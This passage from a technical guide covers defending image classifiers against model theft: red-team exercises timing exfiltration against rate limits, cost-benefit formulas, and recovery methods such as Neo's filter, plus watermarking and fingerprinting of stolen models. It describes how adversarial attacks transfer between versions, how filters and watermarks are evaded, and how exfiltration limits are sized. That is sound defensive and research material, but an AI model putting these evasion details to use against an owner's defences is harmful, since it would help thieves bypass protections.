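An assumed-breach exercise tests the controls by giving a tester the foothold that the threat model describes. It skips the break-in, which saves time and avoids a common excuse, that the result doesn't count because a real attacker would never have got so far. RAND likewise recommends giving outside testers employee credentials, the system's design and its code. A typical exercise has six steps:

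1. **Grant a foothold.** The owner gives the tester one agreed starting point, such as an engineer's account with its normal permissions.
2. **Place a marker.** The target is a harmless file of random numbers, with the same size, location and permissions as the real model. The tester never has to remove the real one.
3. **Set limits.** A written agreement lists the systems the tester may touch, the hours, the methods that are forbidden and a person who can stop the exercise at once.
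4. **Measure.** The tester records the time of each action, and the defenders record when they recognised the intrusion and when they ended it.
5. **Correct the threat model.** Both sides compare their records, and the owner changes any entry that the exercise has proved wrong.
6. **Repeat.** The tester tries again after the fixes, then from a different foothold.

Microsoft follows a similar cycle with its red and blue teams. The blue team, which is always on call, collects evidence, alerts the engineers, decides whether to investigate the activity, works out how far the intruder has got, and plans and carries out the removal. Microsoft also runs an automated tool that repeats a growing set of known attacks in selected environments to check whether its monitoring still detects them. The marker file is an addition for model theft and is not in Microsoft's published account.

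The table gives an invented example for a 500 MB classifier. After the first exercise, the owner reduced the outbound limit from 1 MB to 20 KB per second and added an alert for unusual reads.

| Event | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Tester logs in with the engineer's account | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Tester starts sending the marker file | 0:40 | 1:30 |
| Defenders recognise the intrusion | 5:10 | 2:05 |
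| Defenders end the session | 6:40 | 2:50 |
| Amount sent | All 500 MB, by 0:49 | 96 MB |

The second result should count as a theft, even though less than a fifth of the file left. A real model can be compressed, unlike the random numbers in the test file. RAND advises assuming that a model's useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored file, which here means 50 MB at most. By that standard, a real intruder could have sent everything of value.

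The owner can calculate what would have been enough:

time from the start of the transfer to containment < useful size / outbound rate.

At 20 KB per second, sending 50 MB takes about 42 minutes, but the defenders needed 80 minutes to respond. They would have to halve their response time, or the owner would have to reduce the limit to about 10 KB per second. If the defenders can't reliably respond in less than four hours, the limit has to be about 3.5 KB per second. A service that returns only labels might still work at that rate.

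One good result proves little, because a team that detects only half of all intrusions still has a one-in-eight chance of detecting three out of three. The tester should therefore change the timing and route between exercises, and the owner should keep a record of failures as well as the latest score. RAND also describes a cheaper continuous test, in which a program inside the protected network keeps trying to contact an outside address and the owner learns as soon as it succeeds.

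### Matching the effort to the model

Most classifiers may not justify this much work. Many are cheap to retrain, and outsiders can copy the simplest ones with a few queries. Every approval and expired credential also takes engineers' time, and they may respond by keeping a private copy of the model, which makes theft easier. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

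The objection is right about expensive controls and wrong about cheap ones. Deleting old copies, removing unused permissions and sending logs to another account take hours, and they protect everything else on the same systems. For the rest, the owner can use the expected-loss formula. Since nobody can give a reliable probability of theft, it is easier to calculate how high the probability would have to be for a control to pay for itself:

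break-even probability = yearly cost of the control / (loss from a theft × share of that loss the control prevents).

Suppose a theft would cost $300,000. Separate key storage and better alerts cost $6,000 a year and would prevent half of the loss. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of theft is above 4 per cent, and five years without a theft can't rule out a chance that high. A trusted execution environment costs another $40,000 a year and would prevent a further tenth of the loss. It would break even only at a yearly chance of 133 per cent, which is impossible, so it could never be worth buying for that model.

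The loss should exclude any harm outsiders could already do without the stolen file. For a logistic regression that returns probabilities, that may leave almost nothing. The loss should also include harm to other people, even though it doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The HIV clinic's classifier might be worth little to a competitor, but its theft could expose every patient in the training data.

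| Classifier | Reasonable effort |
|---|---|
| Husky AI | Delete spare copies, and check the file before loading it |
| Content-moderation classifier | Add short-lived credentials, separate keys, alerts and a yearly exercise |
| HIV clinic's classifier | Add approval by two people for every copy, and an exercise after each major change |
| Fraud detector at a large bank | Add a strict outbound limit, independent administration of logs and keys, and a trusted execution environment if the break-even probability is plausible |

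Each row includes the controls in the rows above it. The owner should repeat the calculation when the model's use changes, because a classifier that sorts reports for human review becomes much more valuable to an attacker once it starts removing posts by itself.

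## Restoring a classifier after its file has leaked

Replacing a leaked classifier is less effective than changing a stolen password, because the new classifier has a lot in common with the old one. The owner trains both for the same task, usually on the same data, so adversarial examples often transfer from one to the other. The thief can keep preparing inputs with the old file and submit them to the new version.

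### What a retrained model inherits

Attacks built on a leaked classifier can still work after it is retrained. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, an attack built on a separately trained twin was more than half as damaging as one built on the model itself. Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and choose a malware scanner for it. Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail ran the same version. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, fooled it 90 per cent of the time by changing 13 bytes of a file. They then retrained the network from a different random starting point. Files prepared on the old version, with 10 bytes changed, still fooled the new one 35 per cent of the time, and an attacker who trained extra models did better.

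Collecting new training data is slow and may not be enough. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites a set of 10,015 skin images that took 20 years to collect from two medical sites. It also notes that adversarial examples can transfer between models trained on different data.

Replacing one of the simplest classifiers, such as a logistic regression, is also pointless if the service returns probabilities, because an outsider can recover the new parameters with a few queries. The methods below are for larger models, whose parameters outsiders can't easily reconstruct.

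### The order of the response

The table shows a five-step response to the content-moderation example, in which an intruder used a contractor's account to copy one version of the classifier from a backup.

| Step | What the owner does | On the moderation platform |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Closes the intruder's way in and saves the logs | Disables the contractor's account and ends its open sessions |
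| Establish | Finds out which versions the intruder read, and whether any file changed | Checks the backup's access log, and compares the live file's hash with the approved one |
| Replace | Deploys a version that resists attacks built on the leaked one | Loads a spare version that the contractor's account could never read |
| Watch | Compares new inputs with the leaked version's answers | Sends suspicious posts to human reviewers |
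| Notify | Tells the authorities, customers and anyone else running the same model | Assesses whether the file reveals personal data, and warns any partner that uses it |

The owner should first cut off the intruder's access, because an intruder who can still read files can copy the replacement too. The next step is to find out whether the intruder copied the file or only altered it. The last approved version is safe to restore if the file was only altered, but the owner needs a new version if it was copied. If the logs don't show which happened, the owner should assume that the intruder read every version the compromised account could open.

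Notification is last in the table, but its deadline may start as soon as the owner learns of the breach, so the assessment should begin during the second step. If the attacker altered the classifier, the owner also needs to find the users who received wrong answers and review those decisions.

The owner has to decide what to run until the replacement is ready. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) consider it undesirable either to leave the leaked model in service or to take the service offline. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, they suggest training spare versions in advance, so that the owner can swap one in immediately. Spares add to the inventory of copies. A spare in the same registry as the live model would probably leak with it, so spares should be kept offline or under a separate account.

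### Versions with hidden training data

Shan and colleagues introduced the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), which is how many successive leaks a model owner can recover from before attacks built on the leaked versions succeed again. An NBR of 0 means one leak is enough to defeat every replacement. They also built a recovery system called Neo, which combines deliberately different versions of the model with a filter for attacks built on the leaked ones.

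To make the versions differ, Neo adds unrelated pictures to the training data. For example, the owner of a classifier for animals and vehicles might add stop signs to the training pictures labelled "cat" and a different traffic sign to those labelled "truck". The classifier gets no new labels, but it learns that stop signs count as cats. The next version gets other pictures, so its answers differ slightly from the old version's in places where ordinary inputs seldom fall. Training minimises

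loss on the real task + λ × loss on the hidden data,

where λ sets how much the hidden data counts.

A large classifier needs many sets of hidden pictures, so Neo produces them with an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. The owner can also reuse a set by attaching it to a different label. A thief might try to separate the part of the network that handles hidden pictures from the part that does the real task. To make this harder, Neo also trains the network to produce similar internal values for hidden and real pictures with the same label.

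### The filter

Replacing a leaked classifier with a different version is not enough on its own. In Shan and colleagues' tests with the filter off, an average of 86.6 per cent of attacks built on a leaked version also fooled the next version.

The filter relies on the way those attacks are made. The attacker adjusts an input until the leaked version is almost certain of the wrong label. The new version may give the same wrong label, but usually with less confidence, because the attacker couldn't adjust the input to suit it. Let y be the label that the new version gives to the input x. For each leaked version, the filter calculates

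loss of the new version on (x, y) − loss of the leaked version on (x, y),

where the loss is −ln(probability given to y). It takes the largest of these differences, D(x), and flags the input if

D(x) ≥ T.

| Input | Probability of y, new version | Probability of y, leaked version | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack built on the leaked version | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.61 − 0 = 1.61 |
| Ordinary picture | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 |

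A probability of 0.20 is enough to decide the label if there are ten labels and none of the others scores higher.

The owner sets the threshold T using ordinary inputs and recalculates it after each leak. With 1,000 inputs and an acceptable false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the owner chooses T so that only the 50 largest differences reach it. On CIFAR-10, the differences for ordinary pictures stayed below about 0.5 after one leak, while those for PGD attacks were around 1.6.

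Shan and colleagues also give a proof for a simplified case, using squared error as the loss. Suppose the leaked model's output misses the attacker's target by e, and the new model's output is shifted by a distance d, so that it misses by e + d. The difference in loss is

(e + d)² − e² = d² + 2ed.

If e stays between −g and g, the difference is at least d(d − 2g), which is 0.15 for d = 0.5 and g = 0.1. The further apart the versions are, the larger the difference the filter can look for. The proof assumes that both models are linear with the same slope near the attack, so it explains the idea for deep networks but does not guarantee the result.

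The formula also suggests a problem for yes/no classifiers. If the service returns the more probable of two labels, the new version gives that label a probability of at least 0.5, so its loss and D(x) are both at most ln 2 (about 0.69). With ten labels the limit is ln 10 (about 2.30). All four of Neo's test tasks had at least seven labels, so the owner of a spam filter would need to test whether the smaller range still separates attacks from ordinary mail.

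### How many leaks Neo survived

Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions of the classifier for each of four image tasks and attacked them with three gradient-based methods, PGD, CW and EAD. The attacker always tried to produce a specific wrong label. After several leaks, the attacker optimised each input against all the leaked versions together. The researchers counted a recovery as successful if at most 20 per cent of the attacks worked. The table gives the average NBR at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

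| Task | Labels | Accuracy, standard model → Neo | NBR, PGD | NBR, CW | NBR, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 92.1% → 91.4% | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin cancer | 7 | 83.3% → 82.9% | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | 1,283 | 99.5% → 99.3% | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 78.5% → 77.9% | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

After a single leak, the filter flagged at least 99.3 per cent of attacks on every task. It caught a smaller share as the attacker collected more leaked versions, because an input that fools seven models at once fits each one less closely. By the seventh leak on CIFAR-10, it caught 81 per cent of PGD attacks. More heavily optimised attacks were easier to catch because they fitted the leaked versions more closely.

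Shan and colleagues adapted four existing methods for comparison, most of which train models to share as few adversarial examples as possible. Their highest average NBR was 1.8. The paper's introduction gives an NBR below 1 for the methods based on sets of models, but its results show some of them above 1. The paper also gives two values, 9.1 and 9.7, for Neo against CW on CIFAR-10. Neither discrepancy changes the order of the methods.

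The definition of recovery matters more. If 20 per cent of attacks work and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

of at least one success. That may be tolerable where a failed attempt leads to an arrest, as at a face-recognition gate. The group on the moderation platform can submit 1,000 posts a day and would be delighted with one success in five. Shan and colleagues allow for this by letting each owner choose the limit, but a stricter limit means a lower NBR.

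False alarms can be as troublesome as missed attacks. A service with a million inputs a day and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would flag 50,000 honest ones. If there were also 100 attacks, only about one flagged input in 500 would be an attack. After one leak, lowering the rate to 1 per cent does little harm to detection, and the filter still catches at least 98.9 per cent of attacks. After several leaks, lowering the rate weakens the defence more. With no false positives allowed, the average NBR against PGD fell to just over 4 on the weakest task.

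### Attackers who know about the filter

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who had read everything on the server, including the recovery method and the image generator, and who had 10 per cent of the original training data. Such an attacker wants inputs that fit the leaked versions less closely but still fool the new one, yet inputs with a looser fit tend to fool the new one less often. Most attempts lowered the average NBR by less than 1.

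One attack moved each input away from the point where the leaked model was most confident. Fewer than 36 per cent of these inputs fooled the new version, and 37 per cent of those also passed the filter, so at most about 13 per cent succeeded. Another attacker tried to make the leaked model forget its hidden data, then trained it on other hidden pictures to imitate the owner's next version. This attack was the most effective on CIFAR-10, lowering the average NBR against PGD from 7.1 to 5.4. Shan and colleagues expect that someone could design a better attack. This is likely, given the history of defences that fell to attacks designed for them, such as those Athalye and colleagues broke.

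### The cost of keeping old versions

The filter runs every input through each leaked version as well as the new one. After seven leaks, the processing time for one CIFAR-10 image rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds, and for one ImageNet image from 13 to 91 milliseconds. The owner can run the models in parallel to save time, but the total computation still grows with each leak.

Storing the old versions beside the new one also helps the next attacker. Someone who breaks into the server for the first time after the sixth leak gets all seven models. An owner could run the leaked versions on a separate machine, under an account that the serving machine can't use, and exchange only the input and the losses between the two machines. A single intrusion would then be less likely to expose the whole set.

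### Three assumptions to check

Neo depends on the owner noticing the leak, because it adds a leaked version to the filter only after that. Until then, the thief has the live model and the owner is not preparing a replacement. Ding and colleagues also assume that the owner will notice, and they consider this realistic because intrusion detection has improved and harmful wrong answers can be traced back to the model. Both kinds of evidence may be missing when a thief uses a genuine password and the service never learns that an answer was wrong.

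One remedy is to replace the model on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) applies this to a system that detects false readings in power grids. The defense combines the decisions of several models and periodically renews the models, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The moderation platform already releases a new version every four weeks and could treat each retired one as leaked. After 28 weeks, however, the filter would contain seven old versions, and the platform would have to start dropping some or accept the extra computation.

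Recovery depends on the training data staying safe, so the owner is supposed to move them and the hidden pictures to an offline server afterwards. An intruder who has already copied the full training set could train much better imitations than one with 10 per cent of it. An intruder who has the next version's hidden pictures could nearly reproduce that version. The owner therefore needs to find out whether the compromised account could read the training environment and, if so, should generate new hidden data.

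Shan and colleagues assume that the thief has little access to the new version. They leave out attacks that query it, arguing that other defences already protect against these reasonably well. They cite Blacklight, a detector that Eykholt and colleagues partly evaded by placing harmless images between suspicious ones. A thief could also use the leaked file to prepare a nearly successful input, then finish it with a few queries to the new model. After a recovery, the owner should keep the query limits and hide the scores, since these controls regain some value once the live file is secret again.

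### Choosing the hidden data

Neo picks its hidden pictures at random. Ding and colleagues argue that random choices often produce versions with the same weaknesses. They prove this for a two-label classifier that separates points on a plane with a straight line. Well-chosen hidden points can tilt the lines of two versions in opposite directions, so that no input fools both. Two random points have an even chance of tilting them the same way. As the owner adds more versions, some shared weaknesses become unavoidable.

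For neural networks, they choose the versions in four steps:

1. Find test pictures at the edge of their category, judged by the values inside the network, and move those values further from the category's centre.
2. Alter generated images until the network gives them the chosen values, and add them to the training data for the label that needs protection.
3. Train a pool of 50 candidate models, each with different hidden data.
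4. After a leak, attack the candidates using all the leaked versions, and deploy the one that resists best.

The table shows the success rate of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Version 2 faces an attacker with one leaked model, and version 8 faces an attacker with seven.

| Version in service | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen hidden data, no filter | 7% | 26% | 35% | 51% | 61% | 71% | 75% |
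| Chosen hidden data, with Neo's filter | 1% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 22% |

With hidden data chosen at random, 99.9 per cent of attacks fooled version 8 without the filter, and 56 per cent fooled it with the filter. Choosing the data deliberately therefore helped a great deal.

The 56 per cent figure also casts doubt on the earlier results. Shan and colleagues reported that Neo could recover from about seven leaks on CIFAR-10, where recovery means keeping attack success to about 20 per cent. Ding and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures. They used a different set-up, protecting only one label, training for fewer rounds and submitting only attacks that had already fooled an earlier version. By the 20 per cent standard, even their improved method with the filter recovers from only four leaks in the table, or three if the attacker submits only inputs that fool every leaked version.

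Three researchers worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent test of the first. An owner should treat seven to ten recoveries as a favourable laboratory result and plan for fewer. The owner's own NBR would be a better guide. To measure it, the owner can give an internal tester one version of the real classifier, measure how many of the tester's attacks work on the next version, then hand over that version too and repeat.

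Training a pool of 50 candidates on one graphics processor would take about 10 hours for CIFAR-10 and nearly two days for the skin-cancer task, based on the times Ding and colleagues report. Choosing the next version from a finished pool takes less than 15 minutes. The researchers did not test ImageNet because of the amount of computation required.

### Training the replacement to resist the old model

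An owner can also train the replacement against attacks that the thief is likely to use. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) did this in *PubDef* for attackers who prepare inputs on public models. They generated adversarial examples on a few public models trained in different ways, then trained a new model to label those examples correctly. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this method is not designed to resist an attacker who has the new model's own file, so it reduces accuracy much less.

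| Model, on ImageNet | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The owner and the attacker both have the leaked model, just as they both have any public model, so the owner could add it to the models used in training. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test this. They also assumed that the attacker can't train a model, doesn't know the training data and can't run query attacks, but a thief may well have none of these limits. The method is still attractive after a leak because it needs no filter and so adds no processing time per input.

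Nasr and colleagues worked with Google's engineers to develop a defended version of Magika and deploy it in Gmail, which shows that a company can put a replacement of this general kind into service. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to fool it even 20 per cent of the time. Google had published the old file deliberately, so it had no intruder to remove and knew exactly what outsiders had. After most thefts, the owner would have less time and less information.

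A new version can also have weaknesses that the old one lacked. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that some adversarial examples failed against the old model but worked after an update meant to make it more robust. The owner should keep past attack inputs and run all of them on each replacement, including those that have never worked.

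### Watching for attacks built on the old version

An owner who doesn't use Neo to block inputs can still keep the leaked model on an isolated machine and compare its outputs with the new model's. Inputs that the leaked model passes with near certainty and the new model barely passes are worth investigating. So are inputs that the leaked model passes and the new model rejects, since these may be failed attacks. Shan and colleagues' filter ignores failed attacks, but they note that these are easy to find because the two models label them differently.

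The leaked and restored versions of the classifier will also disagree on some honest inputs, so a single disagreement doesn't prove that someone is using the stolen file. Twenty disagreements on inputs from accounts created in the same week are stronger evidence and may be the first sign of such use. Those accounts may also help investigators trace the theft to a person.

### Proving that a found model is the stolen one

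If a stolen classifier turns up inside a competitor's product, the owner may need to prove where it came from. A watermark is a secret mark that the owner puts in the model before releasing it. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes two main kinds. One is a pattern in the parameters, which the owner can check only by inspecting the suspect's file. The other is a set of trigger inputs that the owner makes the model mislabel, which can be checked by querying the suspect's model. The release record should mention this second kind, because it is a backdoor and someone could later mistake it for an intruder's.

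Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, describe the test for trigger inputs. The owner generates 50 strange inputs from a secret key and gives each a random label. An unrelated model with C labels matches any one of them with probability 1/C, so the chance of at least m matches is

the sum, for j from m to 50, of (number of ways to choose j of 50) × (1/C)^j × (1 − 1/C)^(50 − j).

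With ten labels, an unrelated model would match about five by chance, and it would reach 14 matches less than once in 1,000 trials. With two labels, the owner would need 37 matches for the same confidence.

A dishonest claimant could query someone else's model and then present its answers as a watermark. To rule this out, the owner records a hash of the secret key with a trusted party before deployment. The record shows that the triggers existed before the dispute.

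Poursiami and colleagues tested this mainly on hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each category as one very long list of numbers, with ordinary neural networks for comparison. The mark survived further training of the two hyperdimensional types that are trained by correcting their errors. But with both hyperdimensional classifiers and neural networks, when an attacker queried the marked model and trained a new one on its outputs, the copy could do much of what the original did but no longer had the mark. A thief with the file can make those queries privately and without limit, and so can remove the evidence given enough time.

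Earlier tests of watermarks in neural networks were also discouraging. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examined 11 schemes. Each failed against at least two of six existing removal attacks, and attacks designed with knowledge of the schemes broke all 11. *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (2021) tested schemes against a wider set of removal attacks than their inventors had used, and attributed the poor results to flaws in the usual way of evaluating them. A suspect model without a watermark may therefore still be a copy, though a surviving watermark is good evidence of copying.

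A fingerprint uses peculiarities that the model already has, so the owner can prepare one after the theft. The owner collects unusual inputs, such as adversarial examples, and checks whether the suspect gives the same answers as the leaked version. In the clothing-image experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, separately trained twins agreed on 67.1 per cent of adversarial examples. If each answer were independent, a twin would agree on 30 out of 30 with a probability of

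0.671^30 ≈ 0.000006.

Real answers are not fully independent, so the owner should run the same test on several separately trained models to see how often they agree. Further training by the thief would also make the fingerprint harder to recognise.

Both techniques require querying a suspect model, so they work only against thieves who make the stolen classifier available for public use. If a group runs the moderation classifier on its own computers and submits only finished posts, the platform has no model to test.
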